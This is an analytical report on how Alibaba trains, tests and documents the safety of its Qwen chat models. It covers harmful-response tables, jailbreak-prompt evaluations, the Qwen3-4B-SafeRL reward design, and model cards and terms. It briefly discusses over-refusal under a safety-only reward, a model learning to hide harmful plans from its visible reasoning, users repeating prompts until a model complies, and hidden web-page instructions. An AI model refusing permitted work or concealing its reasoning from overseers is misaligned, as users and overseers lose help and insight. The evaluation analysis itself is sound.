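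In the fourth stage, general reinforcement learning, the team targeted five abilities: following instructions, following formats, preference alignment, using tools, and specialised tasks such as answering from retrieved documents. The team says preference alignment improves "helpfulness, engagement, and style", and credits a reward model trained on human preference data with improving engagement and helpfulness. The report's main text mentions no reward for harmlessness in any of the four stages.

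Alibaba may still have trained Qwen3 to refuse. It seems quite likely that the human preference data was the same kind that the team labelled for harmlessness in Qwen2.5, since the team had already built that labelling system. The 20 or more tasks could also include a safety task that the team didn't name. For some tasks, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored the response against a reference answer, which could be a refusal. The report doesn't say whether any of these possibilities is true.

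The team measured how Qwen3-32B changed from stage to stage on 13 tests of abilities such as instruction following, tool use and mathematics, but none of them measures refusals. A refusal test would be useful because later training sometimes weakened earlier skills. In thinking mode, the score on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, fell from 83.8 after the second stage to 81.4 after the fourth, and the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 68.4 to 65.7. The team accepted these losses in return for a more versatile model. Refusals might also weaken as the model learns to be more engaging, or they might improve.

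Thinking mode adds another condition to test, because users can limit how long the model reasons. At the limit, the software stops the reasoning and inserts an instruction to answer. The Qwen team says it didn't explicitly train the model to answer from unfinished reasoning, and that this ability emerged from combining the thinking and non-thinking modes. A model that usually recognizes a dangerous request halfway through its reasoning might answer differently if it is interrupted earlier. A single refusal rate for the whole model might not show this difference.

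### Smaller models that learn from larger ones

Only Qwen3's two largest models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through all four stages. The other six were trained from them by distillation, in which a smaller "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher". In the first phase, the student trains on responses that teachers generated in both modes. In the second, the student generates its own responses, and training moves its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's by reducing the KL divergence between the two.

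Distillation passes on refusals if the prompts include requests that the teacher refuses. The team doesn't say how many of the prompts were harmful requests, if any. Without examples of the teacher refusing, the student's refusals would have to come from generalising other behaviour or from pretraining.

Even on harmful prompts, a student model can closely match its teacher on average and still behave very differently. Suppose the teacher begins its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 95% of the time and with compliance 5% of the time. Training moves the student from 60% refusal and 40% compliance to 90% and 10%. The KL divergence, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, falls from about 0.33 to 0.017, which looks close to perfect, but the student still complies twice as often as the teacher. The gap may be even harder to notice in a long answer, where the choice to refuse or comply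 is made in only the first few tokens.

The team's own results show that students match their teachers unevenly. IFEval tests whether a model obeys precise instructions, such as a limit on length. With thinking mode off, the scores were:

| Model | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.7 |
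| Teachers: Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B | 83.2 each |

The students with 8 billion parameters or more roughly match their teachers, while the smallest is almost 29 points behind. Refusals could follow a similar pattern, particularly for disguised requests that a small model might not detect as harmful. But a small model might also refuse too often because it can't distinguish a chemistry lesson from a request for a weapon. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* doesn't resolve this, because its evidence for distillation concerns other abilities. To show that distillation was efficient, the team compared it with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, using only mathematics and coding queries. Distillation gave better results and took 1,800 GPU hours (hours of processor time) instead of 17,920.

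A developer would therefore need to test each student's refusals in both modes before relying on what it learned from the teacher. The team later gave one of these students, Qwen3-4B, separate safety training in an experiment called Qwen3-4B-SafeRL.

### After the Qwen3 report

Later accounts of safety in post-training are brief. The question-and-answer pairs in Alibaba Cloud's January 2026 statement resemble the safety examples that Bai and colleagues described in 2023.

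Singh reported safety data for Qwen4-Max on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The post-training passages in the four general reports mention none of these subjects. But "safety data" could mean refusals of dangerous requests, safe answers to legitimate scientific questions, or examples for training a separate filter.

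## What harmfulness results has Alibaba published?

Alibaba appears to have published harmful-response rates for only two ordinary Qwen chat models. The Qwen team tested Qwen2-72B-Instruct on four kinds of harm in 2024, and in 2025 it tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, as the starting point for a safety experiment. Most of its other safety and alignment scores don't measure how often a model gives harmful responses.

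### The first Qwen

Bai and colleagues compared their 2023 chat models with others on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning. They had reservations about how well such benchmarks measure a chat model, so they also ran the human evaluation with 300 Chinese instructions. For each instruction, three annotators ranked answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and from three versions of Qwen-Chat. They reported how often each model won, tied or lost against GPT-3.5.

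The team doesn't list safety among the subjects of the instructions or report a separate score for it. Annotators could have marked down a harmful answer under "other relevant factors", but only if an instruction had prompted one, and a single win rate wouldn't show that they had done so.

When Alibaba released Qwen-14B, one critic complained on Twitter that it came with no ethical evaluation, data sources, misuse assessment, red teaming or anything else resembling best practice. The complaint seems right about testing. The report has no section on safety or misuse, and its evaluation of the chat models includes no results on either. Bai and colleagues name broad types of data source, such as public web pages, encyclopedias, books and code, but not the particular sites or collections. The claim that nothing resembled best practice is overstated, because the team filtered out offensive text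 and annotated safety examples for training, though it didn't report how well either step worked.

Qwen-14B scored below GPT-3.5 in Alibaba's benchmark tests. The public could already use GPT-3.5, so Qwen-14B probably added little to what a malicious user could do. But Alibaba could not control downloaded copies of Qwen-14B, whereas OpenAI could cut off its users.

### Qwen2's safety table

The *Qwen2 Technical Report* has a section called "Safety & Responsibility", in which Yang and colleagues tested how models respond to requests about illegal behaviour, fraud, pornography and privacy. They collected prompts "prone to jail-breaking" and checked whether each model gave a safe response by rejecting the request. They compared Qwen2-72B-Instruct with GPT-4 and with Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The figures are the percentage of responses that were harmful,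 so lower is better:

| Type of request | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal behaviour | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.87% |
| Fraud | 2.41% | 3.40% | 8.49% |
| Pornography | 22.91% | 23.63% | 33.82% |
| Privacy | 2.47% | 3.37% | 15.03% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that Qwen2 performs better than GPT-4 and significantly better than Mixtral. They also say Qwen2 has much room to improve, especially on pornography, which they describe as difficult even for humans to judge.

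The section leaves out several details needed to interpret the table. Yang and colleagues call the test multilingual but don't name the languages or give results for each. They don't give the number of prompts or say whether people or a model judged the responses. They also don't say which version of GPT-4 they used, although they list exact versions in their comparison of multilingual ability.

Alibaba tested only the largest of the five Qwen2 models for harmfulness. The Qwen2 Technical Report describes the 7-billion-parameter model as widely used because it runs on a processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, but gives no harm score for it. Other results in the report suggest that the smaller model could behave quite differently. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, Qwen2-7B scored 54.7 and Qwen2-72B scored 77.6.

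The test also had no harmless requests, as far as the description shows. A model that refused everything would score 0.00 in all four rows, so a low score could reflect either good judgement or excessive caution. Qwen2's good scores on ordinary tasks make blanket refusal very unlikely, but it might still refuse some harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about sexual health.

Yang and colleagues list "red teaming exercises" among their safety measures at the start of their evaluation of chat models, and say that the sections that follow give the methods and results. The safety section doesn't describe a separate red teaming exercise, so they may have meant the test with jailbreak prompts.

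### The results by language

Qwen's launch post for Qwen2, published a month before the technical report, includes a version of the same table covering nine languages. Qwen took the prompts from a source it calls "Jailbreak" and translated them. It left out Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, saying that Llama 3 doesn't handle multilingual prompts effectively. Llama 3 is the main rival in the post's other comparisons of chat models, and Qwen could still have compared it with Qwen2 in English.

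The results for pornography vary a great deal by language:

| Language | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x22B | Qwen2-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 43% | 47% | 53% |
| English | 37% | 67% | 63% |
| Arabic | 15% | 26% | 15% |
| Spanish | 48% | 64% | 50% |
| French | 3% | 19% | 7% |
| Korean | 17% | 29% | 10% |
| Portuguese | 47% | 57% | 47% |
| Thai | 13% | 17% | 10% |
| Vietnamese | 22% | 26% | 22% |
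| Average | 27% | 39% | 31% |

On this average Qwen2 does worse than GPT-4, by 31% to 27%. In the technical report it does slightly better, by 22.91% to 23.63%. The difference disappears if Chinese and English are left out of the average:

| Category | Model | Post, nine languages | Post, without Chinese and English (calculated) | Technical report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | GPT-4 | 3% | 3.3% | 3.40% |
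| Fraud | Qwen2 | 2% | 2.4% | 2.41% |
| Pornography | GPT-4 | 27% | 23.6% | 23.63% |
| Pornography | Qwen2 | 31% | 23.0% | 22.91% |
| Privacy | GPT-4 | 3% | 3.3% | 3.37% |
| Privacy | Qwen2 | 2% | 2.6% | 2.47% |

The figures for Mixtral match in the same way, and GPT-4 and Qwen2 both score zero on illegal behaviour in every language. The team almost certainly left Chinese and English out of the average in the technical report, though the report doesn't say so. Qwen2 does worst relative to GPT-4 on pornography in these two languages, which are probably the ones that matter most to Qwen2's users.

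A plausible innocent explanation is that the team used "multilingual" to mean every language except its main two, Chinese and English. In the technical report, the team also had people grade the models' multilingual ability in ten languages, which did not include either one. A reader of the report would still get the wrong impression of how Qwen2 compares with GPT-4 in Chinese and English.

The wording also changed. In June, Qwen said that Qwen2 "performs comparably to GPT-4" on safety, based on significance tests whose results it doesn't give. In July, Yang and colleagues wrote that Qwen2 performs better than GPT-4. The same month, Qwen stated in a new footnote to the post that the technical report takes precedence wherever results for instruction-tuned models differ. The footnote is attached to the general benchmark results, so it may not have been meant for the safety table.

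In its news article about the release, Alibaba says the models "achieved good performance in safety and responsibility". It mentions fraud and privacy violations but not pornography, the category with by far the highest rate.

### Could the test separate Qwen2 from GPT-4?

Whether "better" or "comparable" is the right word depends on the number of prompts. If two models have harmful-response rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of prompts per model at which the gap becomes statistically significant at the usual 95% level is roughly:

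$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The numerator reflects how much each measured rate varies by chance. The denominator is the square of the gap between the rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. For fraud, the rates are 0.0340 for GPT-4 and 0.0241 for Qwen2. The bracket is 0.0328 + 0.0235 = 0.0564 (before rounding) and the squared gap is 0.000098, so the formula gives about 2,200 prompts per model.

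| Category | Prompts to separate Qwen2 from GPT-4 | Prompts to separate Qwen2 from Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal | No gap | About 50 |
| Fraud | About 2,200 | About 105 |
| Pornography | About 26,500 | About 130 |
| Privacy | About 2,700 | About 40 |

The percentages in the launch post suggest that the team used 30 prompts in each of the four categories for Chinese and English, since every figure for those languages matches a whole number out of 30. For example, 37% is 11 out of 30 and 63% is 19 out of 30. Figures such as 4% and 26% in other languages suggest slightly fewer prompts, perhaps because some translations were unusable. The seven languages in the technical report therefore probably had at most 210 prompts per category combined.

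That is enough data to support the claim that Qwen2 is safer than Mixtral on these prompts. Ranking Qwen2 against GPT-4 would take more than ten times as much data for fraud or privacy and more than a hundred times as much for pornography, so "comparable" was the more accurate description of those two models.

The formula is only a guide. It treats every prompt as independent, but the same 30 requests in seven languages provide less information than 210 different requests. Both models presumably answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt could reduce the number needed. The formula also gives only the number of prompts at which an observed gap would be just significant. The team would need about twice as many for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

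Even a score of zero has a margin of error. If Qwen2 gave no harmful responses to 210 prompts about illegal behaviour, its true rate of harmful responses to such prompts could still be as high as about 1.4%.

The largest gap between Qwen2 and GPT-4 in any one language is on pornography in English, where GPT-4 does better. The formula gives 27 prompts for a gap that size, so 30 would be just enough. But the post compares the two models 36 times (in four categories for each of nine languages), and the largest of 36 gaps will often look significant by chance.

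### Qwen2.5's reward model

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* also gives safety scores, but they are for the reward model, not the chat models that people use. The 92.71% on Reward Bench, for example, measures how well the reward model compares existing responses, not how often Qwen2.5 writes harmful ones. The scores are still useful for judging the training method, since a reward model that couldn't recognise harm would be a bad sign.

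The Qwen2.5 technical report gives no harmful-response rate for any Qwen2.5 chat model. In July 2024 the team had named pornography as the area where Qwen2 most needed to improve, but readers of the Qwen2.5 report, published five months later, could not tell whether the newer models did better in that area.

### What the "alignment" benchmarks measure

Several Qwen reports have a group of results labelled "Alignment", which a reader might take for safety results. In Qwen2's case, Yang and colleagues list five benchmarks under that heading:

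| Benchmark | What it measures | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers over more than one turn of conversation | 9.12 | 8.95 |
| MixEval | General questions, chosen so that results approximate human votes on the website Chatbot Arena | 86.7 | 84.0 |
| Arena-Hard | Quality of answers to difficult user requests | 48.1 | 41.1 |
| IFEval | Obedience to precise instructions, such as a word limit | 77.6 | 77.3 |
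| AlignBench | Quality of answers in Chinese | 8.27 | 7.42 |

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* keeps IFEval, Arena-Hard and AlignBench and adds two writing tests, Creative Writing v3 and WritingBench. These benchmarks measure whether a model follows instructions, writes well and gives answers that people or an automated judge prefer, and none of them produces a harmful-response rate.

Refusals usually score badly on tests like these. If a benchmark included a request for a fraudulent email in under 100 words, a model that wrote one in 90 words would meet the length requirement and give the judge something to grade, while a model that politely declined would probably get a low score for helpfulness. The benchmarks mostly contain ordinary requests, so this seldom happens, but a higher score still can't show that a model has become more careful.

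Following instructions has some value for safety. A company that uses Qwen in a children's product may tell it to avoid certain subjects, and a model that ignores such instructions is harder to control. But the ability to follow instructions also makes the model more useful to someone with a harmful request.

Alibaba blurred this distinction in its Qwen2 announcement. Under the heading "Responsible AI", the announcement says the models' output shows "better alignment with human values", and the first evidence it gives is their performance on benchmarks such as MT-Bench.

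### Images, speech and later releases

Alibaba doesn't appear to have published a harmful-response rate in its reports on Qwen3-VL, Qwen3-ASR or Qwen3.5-Omni. This hardly matters for Qwen3-ASR, which transcribes speech and has little reason to refuse. It matters more for Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5-Omni, which answer questions about images or sound. A model that refuses a typed harmful request may still answer the same request when it is written inside an image or spoken aloud, so a good refusal rate for the text models wouldn't show that these two models refuse as reliably.

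Alibaba also seems to have published no such rate for the main releases from Qwen3.5 to Qwen4-Max. The reported findings on Qwen4-Max are about dangerous capabilities instead.

### The Qwen3-4B-SafeRL experiment

The Qwen team's most detailed safety results appear in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of classifiers that check prompts and responses for harm. To demonstrate a use for the classifiers, the team used one to give extra safety training to Qwen3-4B, a chat model with 4 billion parameters, and published the model's scores before and after the training.

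The classifier labels text safe, controversial or unsafe. "Controversial" means that reasonable people or different applications might disagree. Its definition of harm is much broader than the four categories in the Qwen2 test:

- violence, including instructions for making weapons
- non-violent crime, such as hacking or theft
- sexual content
- personal information
- suicide and self-harm
- unethical acts, such as discrimination, threats and harassment
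- politically sensitive topics
- copyright violation

A ninth category, for jailbreak attempts, applies only to prompts.

The Qwen team defines the political category as deliberately creating or spreading false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. It tested this category on its own Chinese dataset using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of texts it flags that are actually harmful. When classifying responses, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 90.3 in its strict setting, while seven classifiers from other developers scored between 17.5 and 46.5. The other classifiers evidently don't flag much of the political content that Alibaba's does, so Alibaba's definition of "safe" differs somewhat from theirs.

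#### How the training worked

The team's first reward gave a response 1 if the classifier labelled both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise, including when it labelled either one controversial. With this reward, the model could learn to refuse everything, because a refusal is nearly always safe.

The team therefore also tried a combined reward, which it calls the hybrid reward. It uses a separate reward model, WorldPM, to score how helpful the answer is. With *x* as the prompt, *t* as the reasoning, *y* as the answer and *W* as the helpfulness score, the reward is:

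$$r(x,t,y)=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\,W(x,y)) & \text{if } t \text{ or } y \text{ is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\,W(x,y)) & \text{if } y \text{ is a refusal}\\ W(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An unsafe response can't earn more than −10, however helpful it is, and a refusal can't earn more than −5. The best result is a safe answer that still helps. Suppose someone asks how to read a partner's messages in secret (the helpfulness scores are invented):

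| Response | Helpfulness score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how to install monitoring software | 8 | −10 |
| Refuses in one sentence | −1 | −5 |
| Suggests how to raise the worry with the partner | 4 | 4 |
| Rambles harmlessly without answering | −7 | −7 |

The last row shows that the formula can reward a harmless but useless answer less than a refusal, which gives the model some incentive to refuse when it can't give a more useful answer. How often this happened depends on the range of WorldPM's scores, which the team doesn't report.

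Because the reward also covers the reasoning, a model that plans something harmful and then declines still gets a reward of −10 or less. This discourages dangerous material in the reasoning, which users of a downloaded model can read. It might also teach the model not to write such plans down while still acting on them, and the published scores wouldn't show that.

The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a dataset of plain and disguised harmful requests. Qwen3-4B answered each prompt eight times, and the team kept only those that drew both safe and unsafe answers, since these are the most useful for training. That left about 13,700 samples with thinking mode on and 6,700 with it off.

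These numbers show that Qwen3-4B answers thousands of harmful prompts safely on some attempts and unsafely on others. Anyone who runs the model at home can repeat such a prompt until it complies, so a rate based on one attempt per prompt would understate how often a persistent user could get an unsafe answer.

#### The results

The team tested the models on another part of WildJailbreak, with 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. It didn't use Qwen3Guard to judge the results, because a model can learn to please the classifier that trained it without becoming safer. The judges were Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, a much larger Qwen model, and WildGuard, a classifier from other researchers. WildGuard also counted refusals. The safety columns show the percentage of responses judged safe, so higher is better:

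| Model | Safe (Qwen judge) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard-v2 | AIME'25 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thinking off** | | | | | | | |
| Ordinary Qwen3-4B | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Safety reward only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Combined reward | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| **Thinking on** | | | | | | | |
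| Ordinary Qwen3-4B | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Safety reward only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Combined reward | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The simple reward failed in the way the team expected. The model became almost perfectly safe by refusing more than 95% of the time. Without the refusal column, it would look like the best of the three, and Qwen2's safety table has no such column.

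The combined reward made the model much safer without increasing refusals. Its other abilities declined only slightly in most cases. The largest drop was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the score fell from 55.9 to 51.2 with thinking on. The team's claim that the model "retains high general capability" is fair, although the model appears to have lost some ability in science.

The refusal rate may not measure only how often the model turns down harmless requests. Figures such as 5.3%, 6.5% and 96.6% don't correspond to a whole number of prompts out of 210, so the team probably counted refusals of harmful prompts too, unless it averaged several runs. If so, the table doesn't show separately whether the trained model refuses harmless requests less often than before.

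The table also shows that an alignment benchmark can fail to reflect large differences in safety. With thinking off, the ordinary model scores 9.5 on Arena-Hard-v2, the team's alignment test, and the model that refuses nearly everything on the safety test scores 8.5. Yet the Qwen judge rates 47.5% of the ordinary model's responses safe, compared with 99.7% for the model that refuses.

#### The two judges disagree

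With thinking off, the model trained with the combined reward has a harmful-response rate of 1.9% according to WildGuard and 13.5% according to the Qwen judge. In its main summary, the team cites WildGuard's safety rate, which rose from about 60% to over 97%. The Qwen judge's scores also improved greatly, but they give much less reason for confidence in the finished model.

It isn't clear which judge is more accurate. WildGuard makes many mistakes, with an F1 score of 75.4 on harmful responses in one of the English tests in the same paper. The Qwen judge isn't fully independent, because the team used an earlier version of it to help label Qwen3Guard's training data. This could have made it lenient towards the trained model, but it was stricter than WildGuard in every row.

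Some of the disagreement probably comes from the judges' different thresholds for harm. The team found the same problem when it tested Qwen3Guard on prompts. On a dataset called Aegis, its 4-billion-parameter classifier scored 90.8 when it counted controversial prompts as unsafe and 76.3 when it counted them as safe. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the corresponding scores were 68.3 and 80.7. A similar choice could have substantially raised or lowered Qwen2's pornography rate, so it matters that Yang and colleagues don't identify their judge.

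#### What the "before" row shows

The standard Qwen3-4B gave harmful responses 35.3% or 52.5% of the time with thinking off, depending on the judge, and 41.0% or 56.2% with thinking on. These are the only known harmful-response rates Alibaba has published for a standard Qwen3 chat model. They suggest that whatever safety training Qwen3-4B received before release often failed against jailbreak prompts.

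In the same paper, the team says that safety-trained chat models rarely produce unsafe output, so it used a model without such training to write unsafe examples for Qwen3Guard. The claim may be true of plain requests, but many WildJailbreak prompts are disguised. Someone asking ordinary questions would see far fewer harmful answers than these percentages suggest.

Thinking mode seems to have made the ordinary model slightly less safe, by 3.7 points when scored with the Qwen judge and 5.7 with WildGuard. By the formula used for Qwen2, detecting the smaller gap takes about 1,400 prompts, so 2,000 harmful prompts should be enough. The team doesn't say whether it gave the judges the reasoning as well as the final answer. If it did, part of the difference could come from reasoning that discusses something harmful before the model declines.

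These results don't extend to the larger Qwen3 models, because the team tested only Qwen3-4B, which learned from larger models instead of going through all four stages of post-training. A larger model might recognise more disguised requests, but it might also follow an elaborate jailbreak that would confuse a small model, and then give a more competent answer. The team didn't test which effect is stronger.

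The difference between these rates and Qwen2's also isn't good evidence that Qwen became less safe, because Qwen2-72B is 18 times the size of Qwen3-4B and the team tested the two models with different prompts and probably different judges. The SafeRL training produced a separate model, so the ordinary Qwen3-4B download is the model in the "before" row.

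## What do the model cards and licences tell people who deploy Qwen?

Many deployers probably rely only on a model's card and licence. Someone who downloads Qwen3-4B sees both, but may never open the Qwen3Guard paper, where Alibaba published Qwen3-4B's harmful-response rates.

### What a model card should contain

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in 2019. They wanted people choosing between models to be able to compare them on ethics and fairness as well as the usual performance scores. They suggested nine sections:

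1. **Model details:** who built the model, when and how, and under what licence.
2. **Intended use:** the uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains that the out-of-scope list should cover uses that people could easily confuse with the intended ones.
3. **Factors:** conditions that could change how well the model works, such as who is using it.
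4. **Metrics:** what the developer measured, and any decision thresholds.
5. **Evaluation data:** which datasets the developer used for testing, and why.
6. **Training data:** the same details for training. In their checklist, which *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reproduces, Mitchell and colleagues accept that this may not be possible in practice.
7. **Quantitative analyses:** results for each group and for combinations of groups, such as women, older people and older women.
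8. **Ethical considerations:** data, human life, mitigations, risks and harms, and use cases, as *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists them.
9. **Caveats and recommendations:** anything else a user should know.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives two worked examples, a smile detector and a classifier of toxic text. Each does one job, so its intended use is easy to write down. A chat model has too many uses to list, but its developer can still rule some out and break down test results by language. In its launch post for Qwen2, Qwen broke down its results on harmful responses by language.

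Many other developers leave gaps in their model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards, found disclaimers in only 11.6% of the limitations sections that developers had filled in. A typical disclaimer was that a model is not a tool for clinical diagnosis.

### The cards for Qwen3 and Qwen3.8

Qwen's card for Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model in the original Qwen3 release of April 2025, starts with the model's strengths: reasoning, creative writing and role-playing, tool use, and support for over 100 languages. It then gives technical details, such as the model's 94 layers and the length of text it accepts, followed by code for running it. Readers have to follow links to the blog, GitHub and the documentation for benchmark results.

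The table compares this card and the one for the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max with the 2019 proposal.

| Proposed section | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Size, structure, text length | Size, structure, text length |
| Intended use | Strengths, but no out-of-scope uses | Strengths, but no out-of-scope uses |
| Factors | Number of languages only | None |
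| Metrics | Left to linked pages | Given for some benchmarks |
| Evaluation data | Left to linked pages | Benchmark names, with notes on many |
| Training data | Names of the training stages only | Names of the training stages only |
| Quantitative analyses | Left to linked pages | Scores on 31 benchmarks, none by group |
| Ethical considerations | None | None |
| Caveats and recommendations | Technical settings | Technical settings |

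Stanford CRFM's graders checked Qwen's technical report and its Hugging Face and GitHub pages for Qwen3-235B-A22B. They found no information on mitigations or on responsible use by developers.

NVIDIA, the chipmaker, publishes its own card for the same model. The "Use Case" section of NVIDIA's *Qwen3-235B-A22B* mostly restates Alibaba's list of strengths as expected uses, so Alibaba could easily have written one itself.

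The 20 benchmark notes in the Qwen3.8 card show that the team can document a test carefully. They cover details such as time limits and the software that ran the model. According to the PaperBench note, for example, the score is an average of three runs of up to 12 hours each, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Documenting a refusal test this way would fix most of the problems with Qwen2's safety table.

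The card also lacks a warning that some of its scores need. Qwen reports 60.2 on HealthBench, a test on health questions, against 55.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and its model has the best result in the table on a finance benchmark. On its Model Governance page, Alibaba says a qualified professional must review AI output before anyone finalises or shares it in high-risk healthcare, legal or financial decisions. The card neither repeats this advice nor links to the page, so a clinic that chose the model for its HealthBench score might never see it.

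The card for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B follows the same pattern, although this model can operate a computer. Qwen reports that it scored 84.3 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, up from 63.9 for Qwen3.6-27B. A model with this kind of access could delete files or obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page, but the card gives no advice on limiting that access. Alibaba says the model can run on consumer-grade hardware, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, so many of its users may be individuals with no security team.

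In a note on one coding benchmark, the Qwen team cites an appendix to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, but only for the test's set-up. The team was evidently familiar with at least part of that system card.

Neither Qwen3.8 card mentions Qwen3Guard, the harm classifier that Alibaba released in 2025. Deployers can download Qwen3Guard and run it alongside a chat model, so a one-line recommendation in the cards would have been useful.

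Qwen's card for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which Dell also carries on its model portal, opens much like the later ones. It lists compatible software and directs people who don't want to run the model themselves to the hosted version, Qwen3.5-Plus.

### Warnings on other cards

The early card for Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-7B*, the first open Qwen model, includes benchmark tables, a link to scripts for reproducing the scores, and a short description of the training data. It covers more of the 2019 list than the Qwen3 card does, but like that card, it has no safety warning.

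Qwen's card for the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B comes closest to naming an out-of-scope use. The team advises against using the model for conversation and suggests post-training it first. The main reason is probably quality, but the advice also helps with safety, since a pretrained model hasn't been trained to refuse requests.

The clearest safety warning is on the card for QwQ-32B-Preview, the experimental reasoning model from November 2024. In the card's list of limitations, under "Safety and Ethical Considerations", the Qwen team says that the model needs better safety measures and that users should be cautious when deploying it.

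An earlier version of this warning was more useful. In it, the Qwen team called the model's safety measures basic and said they needed significant improvement. It warned that the model might give biased or harmful responses and might be open to misuse or to adversarial prompts, which are written to make it misbehave. The team advised users to add their own safeguards and said it was working on better ones for future releases.

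In another edit, Qwen replaced wording that still mentioned harmful content, and the current warning doesn't name any particular harm. The team may just have wanted a shorter list, since it also trimmed the items on mixed languages and circular reasoning, but the cuts removed most of the information a deployer could act on.

Later models whose cards lack such a warning aren't necessarily safer. Alibaba released Qwen3-4B five months after QwQ-32B-Preview, and in Alibaba's own later test, Qwen3-4B gave harmful responses to at least a third of the harmful prompts.

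### The 2023 advice on red teaming

Alibaba gave deployers its most direct advice early, in *Introducing Qwen-7B*, a technical memo added to the project's code repository in August 2023. In a disclaimer near the top, the team warned of "inaccurate, or misleading generation" and said that developers should "perform their own red teaming and provide related security measures before deployment". The team also told developers to follow local regulations and disclaimed liability for any damage.

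The advice is sensible because deployers know things about their own products that Alibaba can't. A bank's chatbot and a homework helper will attract different kinds of abuse, and each may have its own instructions and filters. But red teaming takes skill and money, and the memo gives deployers little to start from. The team says it trained the chat model on "security data" to prevent harmful content, and claims that other open models seem to have too little of this data. The memo reports results on knowledge, coding, mathematics and tool use, but includes no test of whether the security data worked.

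The *Qwen-7B* card doesn't include the disclaimer, though it links to the repository. The two Qwen3.8 cards don't include it either. This is a step backwards even by Stanford CRFM's lenient standard, which gives a developer a point for responsible-use documentation for merely saying that it offers the model as is and that deployers are accountable for using it responsibly. The 2023 disclaimer would probably have earned that point, but the graders gave Alibaba 0 for Qwen3.

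*Technical Report*, a web page about Qwen, lists "extensive red teaming" among the safety measures, but its authorship is unclear, so it isn't a reliable basis for attributing that claim to Alibaba. The memo contains no such claim and isn't evidence that Alibaba did any red teaming itself.

### Terms for hosted models

Customers of closed models such as Qwen3.7-Max have no files to download, so Alibaba's service terms and cloud documentation matter more to them. Stanford CRFM's December 2025 review covered much of this material for Qwen3.

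The terms for Qwen Chat, Alibaba's chatbot, require users to be at least 18. They ban users from compromising critical infrastructure or national security, promoting terrorism, spreading misinformation and producing content for political campaigns. They also ban tailored legal, medical or financial advice, whereas the Model Governance page only requires professional review for such uses. Alibaba reserves the right to use automated monitoring to find violations.

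Alibaba Cloud sells businesses a moderation service that can check text for pornography, terrorism and abuse. It also offers private network connections and controls on who can see data. Stanford CRFM gave Alibaba points for these tools, but none for a bug bounty (payments to outsiders who report flaws) or a process for reporting flaws in the model.

Alibaba also promises 30 days' notice before it retires a dated version of a hosted model, and three months' notice for a main version. This has some value for safety, because a customer who has tested one version's refusals needs time to test its replacement.

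The Qwen Chat terms make independent testing harder by forbidding users to "jailbreak" the service or probe its security. Stanford CRFM found no promise from Alibaba not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith. Someone who followed the 2023 advice by testing the hosted chatbot could be breaking these terms, but the same tests on downloaded Qwen3 weights would be allowed.

### The Model Governance page

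Alibaba says on its *Model Governance* page that it builds responsible AI into every stage of a model's life. The page has headings for algorithm design, model training, safety evaluation, content generation and use guidance. As of September 2026, its plain text has nothing under any of these headings and doesn't identify a test, a result or an evaluator, though the website may show more when a visitor expands a heading.

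The page has more detail on what users may not do. Its specific prohibitions fall into six groups:

- harm to minors, including sexual abuse material
- privacy violations, such as surveillance or facial recognition without consent
- content that promotes violence, terrorism, hatred or self-harm
- fraud, impersonation and disinformation
- exploitation, such as human trafficking
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, unless the law allows it

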